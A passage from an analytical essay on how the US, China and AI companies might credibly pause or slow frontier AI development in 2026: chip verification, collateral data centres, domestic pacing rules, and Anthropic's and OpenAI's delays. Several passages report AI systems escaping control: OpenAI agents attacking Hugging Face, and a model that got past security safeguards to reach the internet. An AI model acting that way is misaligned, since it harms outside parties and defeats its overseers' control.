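According to Hamamoto, declarations would start with companies that had bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing power. Within a year, they would cover every company with more than about 2,800. Each side would then be confident that the other was hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, instead says that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips and move them to audited sites.

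Both countries stop training in the same year, so strictly speaking neither moves first, but the United States has more to lose. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power and an eight-month lead in capability. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept partly because an enforced tie would favour the side that is behind. China would open its data centres to American inspectors before it had gained much from shared research.

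This order lets each side find out, before research resumes in 2030, how many of the other's chips it can account for and whether the monitoring devices work. But the devices would take one or two years to prepare, according to Astral Codex Ten, so a 2029 start requires serious work on them by 2028 at the latest. The initial hardware would cost billions of dollars, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's director. The hardware would then add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

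Kokotajlo worries that chips would keep accumulating during the agreement, so that a race after its collapse could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Gan's shrinking response window reflects the same problem. Plan A therefore uses new data centres as collateral. China would build its own in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, each within the rival's reach in a conflict. Each side would expect to lose these data centres if the deal collapsed, which would discourage a deliberate breakout. But in a crisis, a false alarm might lead one side to destroy the other's expensive equipment while both were still complying.

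The collateral does not reverse the publication of research or protect the final step. By the end of the scenario, people have handed over so much that they could no longer shut the AI systems down. The largest irreversible step therefore comes last, which is risky according to the models of gradualism. The 2035 pause gives researchers time to find out whether AI systems are trustworthy enough for that step, and Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if they are not.

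Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a breach but cannot explain why either state would keep accepting the agreement as its leaders and relative power change. The United States left the 2015 Iran deal despite good inspection reports, which supports his argument. Even Plan A's writers put its chance of happening at only 3 to 15 per cent, Hamamoto reports, while Rodriguez and Cox give 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it.

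### Starting with domestic rules

A few weeks later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then extend the rules abroad. It describes four options, which a government could adopt roughly in this order, choosing either the second or the third:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their best models, for example by using all their computing power to serve outside customers.
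2. Companies use at least 70 per cent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for improving capabilities.
3. Companies may use AI in their own research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a limit.

Companies would publish the research they do with computing power set aside for safety, so that auditors need not separate safety research from capability research. A company that used this computing power for capability work would pay all the costs and share the results with its competitors. The AI Futures Project suggests starting the safety share at about 5 per cent, then raising it if the work improves safety.

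One example of a risk limit is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Three companies operating at that limit for 17 months would together create about a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the limit "enormously high", but estimates that an unrestricted race would carry a 75 per cent risk.

American companies take the first risk, because they slow down while Chinese companies do not have to. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing them would slow China too, since Chinese developers learn from American models and may steal American algorithms. Some support comes from an American industry estimate, cited by the Institute for Progress, that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add about seven months to the American lead. But the industry has an interest in a high figure, and China could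 still advance through its own research.

Before moving to a stricter option, the government would learn whether auditors can tell permitted uses of computing power from forbidden ones, and how much each rule slows progress. It could lift any of these rules quickly, but American companies would not regain whatever lead they had lost. China would learn much less unless it could see the auditors' evidence. If only Americans can check a domestic pause, China may suspect that only the announcements have stopped and that work continues in secret. Kokotajlo now favours starting at home and then inviting China to match the rules. That would work better if the American audits were designed from the start so that foreign inspectors could confirm them.

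### Preparing verification before anyone pauses

The Institute for Progress recommends preparing for a slowdown in case automated AI research becomes dangerous, though it does not call for one now. It proposes starting with a consortium of government and industry that would decide what to verify and give engineers hardware to experiment on. Prize competitions and a pilot data centre would follow. In the most ambitious competition, each team would run real AI work on a small cluster under a mock agreement, and could win prizes either for breaking the agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken it.

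Meanwhile, the United States would use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and joint guidelines for managing risk. The Institute for Progress cites the precedent of Project Vela, an American research programme to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test ban.

Preparation carries little risk. A test cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and the government could cancel the programme at any time. The competition would give the first realistic estimates of how often inspectors miss violations and raise false alarms, rates that currently have to be assumed in models of imperfect inspection. Because preparation costs so little, it is weak evidence of good intentions.

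Other recommendations in the same report may work against this one. The Institute for Progress also wants tighter controls on chip exports, and thinks a full set of measures might extend the American lead to more than two years in the best case. A longer lead would make a first move safer for the United States by raising S. But China would be asked to accept limits after falling further behind, and might see the verification programme as part of an effort to keep China behind.

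### Are coarse checks enough?

The case for coarse checks is that a serious violation needs a great deal of equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners can declare. If a country hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, those chips would need about five and a half years to do what its whole stock could do in a month. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

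Efficiency gains weaken this argument. If each year better algorithms halve the computing needed, the hidden chips could do after six years what the whole stock could do at the start. If the dangerous work needs only a tenth of the stock, the hidden chips could do it in under three years. Plan A's public research might also help a hidden project. The open projects may stay well ahead while they are advancing, but a hidden project could catch up during the 2035 pause.

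Declared sites are a separate problem because their owners may use the same chips for both permitted and forbidden work. The Institute for Progress says leading companies use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that totals, such as the share of computing devoted to training, are not enough to guard against covert development.

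Which side is right depends mainly on the length and type of the agreement. A complete halt to training for a year needs only coarse checks, since inspectors can treat any training as a breach and a cheater can do little with a small hidden stock in that time. A ten-year agreement that allows some research needs detailed checks, which are the least mature. The Institute for Progress similarly warns that without better technology, an attempt to slow AI may turn into an attempt to stop it.

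### Chips compared with missiles and warheads

AI chips are easy to find in a large data centre but hard to find in storage, much as missile silos are easier to find than spare warheads. The Institute for Progress compares tracking chips to tracking the material for nuclear bombs, which also comes from a few plants.

The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker after inspectors have counted the chips. In five years the same chips may produce a much more capable model, while a warhead will be about as destructive as it is today. Unlike a missile, a data centre has civilian uses, and one that serves millions of customers could switch to forbidden training without any change visible from space. Destruction is also harder to prove, because a country can show that it has cut up a bomber but can hardly show that it has deleted every copy of a model.

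A violation of an AI agreement may also matter sooner than a violation of a nuclear one. A few hidden warheads make little difference between countries that each have thousands, but a secret lead in AI could grow if the system helped build its successor. How quickly that would happen is uncertain. Arms control negotiators could spend years defining what counted as a missile. Kokotajlo thinks an AI agreement would need hundreds of officials in constant contact, more like the wartime cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than a treaty that is signed and left to inspectors.

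AI may be easier to limit than nuclear weapons in another respect. Nuclear weapons are unlikely to harm the country that owns them, but Kokotajlo believes that advanced AI might turn on its developers and could help a leader seize power at home. A government that shared those fears would gain less from racing alone, so T might fall below C. But even a full count of the chips in a rival's data centres would not show inspectors whether its leaders shared them.

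## First moves by AI companies and governments, 2023 to 2026

A rival has to judge leaders' intentions by what those leaders say and give up. The heads of AI companies have talked for years about slowing down together, but their companies gave up little until the second half of 2026. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed mainly to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

### Promises to stop if everyone stops

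In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading company did so. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, later argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

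Later in 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop related work and tell its rivals, who would also stop until adequate safeguards were in place. Public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or the law could keep developers to the scheme. They would have less reason to fear pausing first, because one company's bad result would stop everyone. But an exploiter could run weak tests or hide a bad result, so the voluntary version depended on the honesty of the developer that found the danger.

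In January 2026 Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if everyone paused. If sincere, such a remark rules out deadlock, where a side prefers the race to mutual restraint. But it doesn't show what the speaker would do once the others had stopped, because an exploiter, which would cheat if it could, also prefers a joint pause to a race and could honestly say the same.

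Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but the company removed that commitment in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that under the new version, Anthropic instead publishes roadmaps of safety goals and grades its own progress. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

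A trustworthy side in the assurance game could have dropped the pledge for the reason Kaplan gave, but an exploiter would also have dropped it, so the change is weak evidence of which type Anthropic is. It does show that a voluntary pledge lasts only until the company changes its mind. Rivals that had relied on Anthropic's promise would have lost their protection at that point.

By June, Anthropic was calling for a way to slow the whole industry. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, with no treaty obliging them to. In July, AI company staff made their own appeal in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Staff can't make promises for their employers, but they are well placed to notice a secret breach. If enough of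 them want a slowdown, a company that only pretends to slow down has more reason to fear a whistleblower.

### Letting outsiders in

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

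In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a legal requirement for everyone to engage an independent evaluator. In September, Anthropic committed to roughly the same measure as a first step, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Later that month, several companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, advocated similar steps across the industry.

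Of all the companies' offers, this one comes closest to a costly signal. A company that keeps its commitments loses some privacy and staff time by admitting evaluators, whereas one that means to break them also risks exposure. This extra risk doesn't depend on what rivals do, so the offer can be informative even if no rival responds. OpenAI's promise is the clearest case in 2026 of a company responding in kind to another's first move. But OpenAI had other reasons to make it. Its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and outside scrutiny might help restore confidence in OpenAI.

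How strong the signal is depends on what the evaluators can see. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says neither has given them the full access an employee has, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. An exploiter could give the same reason for keeping evaluators away from whatever it wanted to hide. It could also end a voluntary arrangement before a breakout, although that would warn its rivals.

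Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to review internal data and interview staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for much of the change. A company pretending to move slowly might have withheld that estimate. But Anthropic had just sold shares to the public or was about to, and investors may have welcomed it.

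Evaluators can tell a rival whether a company is keeping a promise about its pace of AI development, but they don't slow development by themselves. In September, Anthropic had not yet made such a promise.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its own systems escaped control. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of the model's unauthorised behaviour.

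An exploiter would probably also have made OpenAI's September pause. A company whose models attack strangers faces lawsuits, investigations and damage to its own systems, so for a while it gains more from stopping than from advancing, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI said that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which is plausible. But the pause shows how OpenAI behaves when its training has become dangerous to OpenAI itself, whereas a rival would want to know how it behaves when training is going well and only the wider world is at risk.

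There is little sign that the pauses slowed anyone else. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's plans, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic released two updated models on 9 November. Companies finish training a model before they release it, so these dates don't show how fast either company was training during that period. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's complaint that, without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down on its own initiative can't know whether the others are slowing down too.

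Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn, saying in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had "recently" decided to put off training a new base model for more than a month. The company might have been following OpenAI's example, but the timing is the only evidence for that. Amodei said that Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard and didn't describe the delay as a response to anyone.

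### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He reported several steps the company had taken or was starting to take. The delay affects *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

| Anthropic's step | What it gives up | Why an exploiter might do the same |
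|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining the next model in January, not November | At least six weeks on that model | The time goes partly on protecting its own secrets from theft |
| Keep each new frontier model out of capability research for 14 days | Two weeks of help from its best model | The company itself decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt |
| Move dozens of technical staff to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow | Work on new capabilities | More reliable models are also better products |
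| Hold back general release of some new models | Revenue | A misused model could bring lawsuits and regulation |
| Run its most sensitive models on restricted computers and fix over 18,000 security flaws | Money and convenience | It would almost certainly do this anyway |

The six-week pause in pretraining drew the most attention. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that six weeks is "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and about an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

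The real loss is probably smaller. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and chips for later stages of training anyway. Even with a complete six-week halt, Anthropic would achieve in a year what would have taken about 21 months at its earlier pace, if METR's estimate held for all of its research.

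Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The critic still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law works somewhat like the collateral described earlier, since a company that lies to investors may be penalized. This makes the reported delay more believable, but it doesn't bind Anthropic to wait any longer, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin.

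Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day the essay appeared. Funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. But if investors do reward companies for announcing restraint, a delay costs a company less than it seems to, and an exploiter has more reason to announce one.

The 14-day wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next. If a company trained a leading model every three months, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research about 15 per cent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which at that rate would leave the company working with its previous model most or all of the time. That is still much shorter than the nine months in one of the AI Futures Project's options for slowing American companies.

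Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* points out that Anthropic kept updating its best models during the months in which it says it held others back. It was therefore still earning money from new models, though it may also have held some back. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic made an earlier and longer sacrifice by keeping its Mythos model from general release between February and June. Amodei said that Anthropic had probably lost a large part of a lead of several months as a result.

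Most of these steps, considered individually, would also suit an exploiter that wanted better security or a good reputation. The staff transfers and the delay are harder to explain that way, because rivals could gain ground while Anthropic worked on safety. An outsider has some reason to think better of Anthropic than before, but should put more weight on what its evaluators report than on the company's own list.

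### Starting with disclosure

A proposal in October 2026 was to begin with disclosures, because the first company to publish something loses little if nobody follows. But companies may also gain little from disclosure, and the trust they need depends on the size of the possible loss relative to the possible gain. If the two are equal, going first is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 1/2 chance of following, and shrinking both to a tenth doesn't change that threshold. It falls if the loss shrinks more than the gain. Suppose that disclosing alone leaves a company 0.1 worse off than mutual secrecy, and that mutual disclosure is worth 0.5 more to it than staying silent while its rival publishes. It then needs only a one-in-six chance that the rival will publish too.

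OpenAI made a roughly similar offer in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, then called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved.

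Perplexity figures give rivals useful information that OpenAI could have kept secret. But according to Diario TI, the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and Pachocki accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories. They also don't capture gains from teaching models to reason step by step, so an exploiter could publish accurate figures while advancing quickly on reasoning. The essay also did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check it or say what would happen to a company that broke it.

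Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, but he wants the law to set the limits, whereas OpenAI would leave them to an agreement among laboratories. Under Amodei's proposals, public authorities could stop a company from training or using a model that posed unacceptable risks. American companies have an advantage over rival states because Congress could bind all the companies at once. A company that accepted such a law would be making a conditional commitment, since its rivals in the United States would have to obey it too.

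### Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, by ChinaTechNews.com (2026), compares the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the agreement. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by" November, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" and promised one "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

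Neither side gave up any chips, training or research, and a side that planned to exploit the other would have signed just as readily. A working channel could still make either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and such misreadings raise the trust needed for a first move. The channel could also provide better evidence of intentions later. If one government used it to admit a serious accident that the other had not noticed, the admission would be embarrassing and might help its rival.

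The American position left little room for a slowdown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said people had to watch it and be careful. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November the US government tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad.

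Three days later Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper. The article also reports that Chinese ministries opposed the new chip rules. Xi asked for cooperation without saying what China would stop doing, so his remarks are no better evidence of restraint than the American statements.

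Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails but doesn't explain what they are, and it is the only source for that agreement. An exploiter could easily accept a rule about human control of weapons, because it would probably want its own officers in charge anyway and its rival has no way to check.

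The outcome of the dialogue itself is less clear. Earlier that month, Bessent said the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is uncertain whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

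In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, consultant George Chen says the US and China may start with farm trade because it is easier than AI or chips and could build trust. Schelling recommended a similar approach. But buying soybeans reveals little about what a government would do with a decisive lead in AI.

American policy could reflect either distrust or deadlock. The government might refuse to slow down because it fears a Chinese breakout, even if it would keep an agreement itself, or because it would rather keep its lead than accept any shared limit. A serious American offer to limit training if China accepted inspections would help distinguish these motives, and so would a similar Chinese offer. Neither government seems to have made such an offer publicly.

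### Objections to pacing

Some critics think pacing mainly protects the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that large laboratories can afford the lawyers needed to comply with complicated rules and would end up writing those rules. Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so small firms could ignore them at first. But a challenger would face the rules' full burden just as it was catching up, when established companies would most like it to slow down.

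Whether a limit benefits the leading company depends on its type. A freeze on all companies would preserve the leader's lead, so an exploiter in first place might gladly propose one. It would resist a limit that held back only the leader until the others caught up. Anthropic's own delay is of this second kind, while a waiting period for all new frontier models could protect an existing lead. Le Pogam also asks who would control the officials with the power to shut a model down. Amodei would give regulators defined procedures, but a government that wanted the technology for itself could still abuse that power.

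Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that the company encourages others to race by staying near the front. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped. A rival therefore can't tell whether he would choose a full joint pause over continuing, even though he clearly wants everyone to go more slowly.

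People who argue that a leader should not slow down at all usually assume that the leader is safer than whoever would replace it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives the example of a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of success if it builds advanced AI first and 60 per cent if a rival does. By that company's estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance of success. But several companies can each believe they are the safest, and at most one can be right. If each acts on this belief, none will slow down first, even if all would accept a joint slowdown. Outside evaluators who could compare the companies' safety might weaken the belief in all but one of them.

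Foreign observers may also interpret a company's restraint differently. An analysis hosted by Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's public limits on military use as a protective layer around its work for the American armed forces. A reader who shares that view may see a six-week delay to secure the company's models as preparation for competition with China. Amodei's plan for working with China gives that interpretation some support, because it also calls for keeping the controls on chip exports. Those controls make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they give China less reason to believe that the Americans want both sides to hold back.
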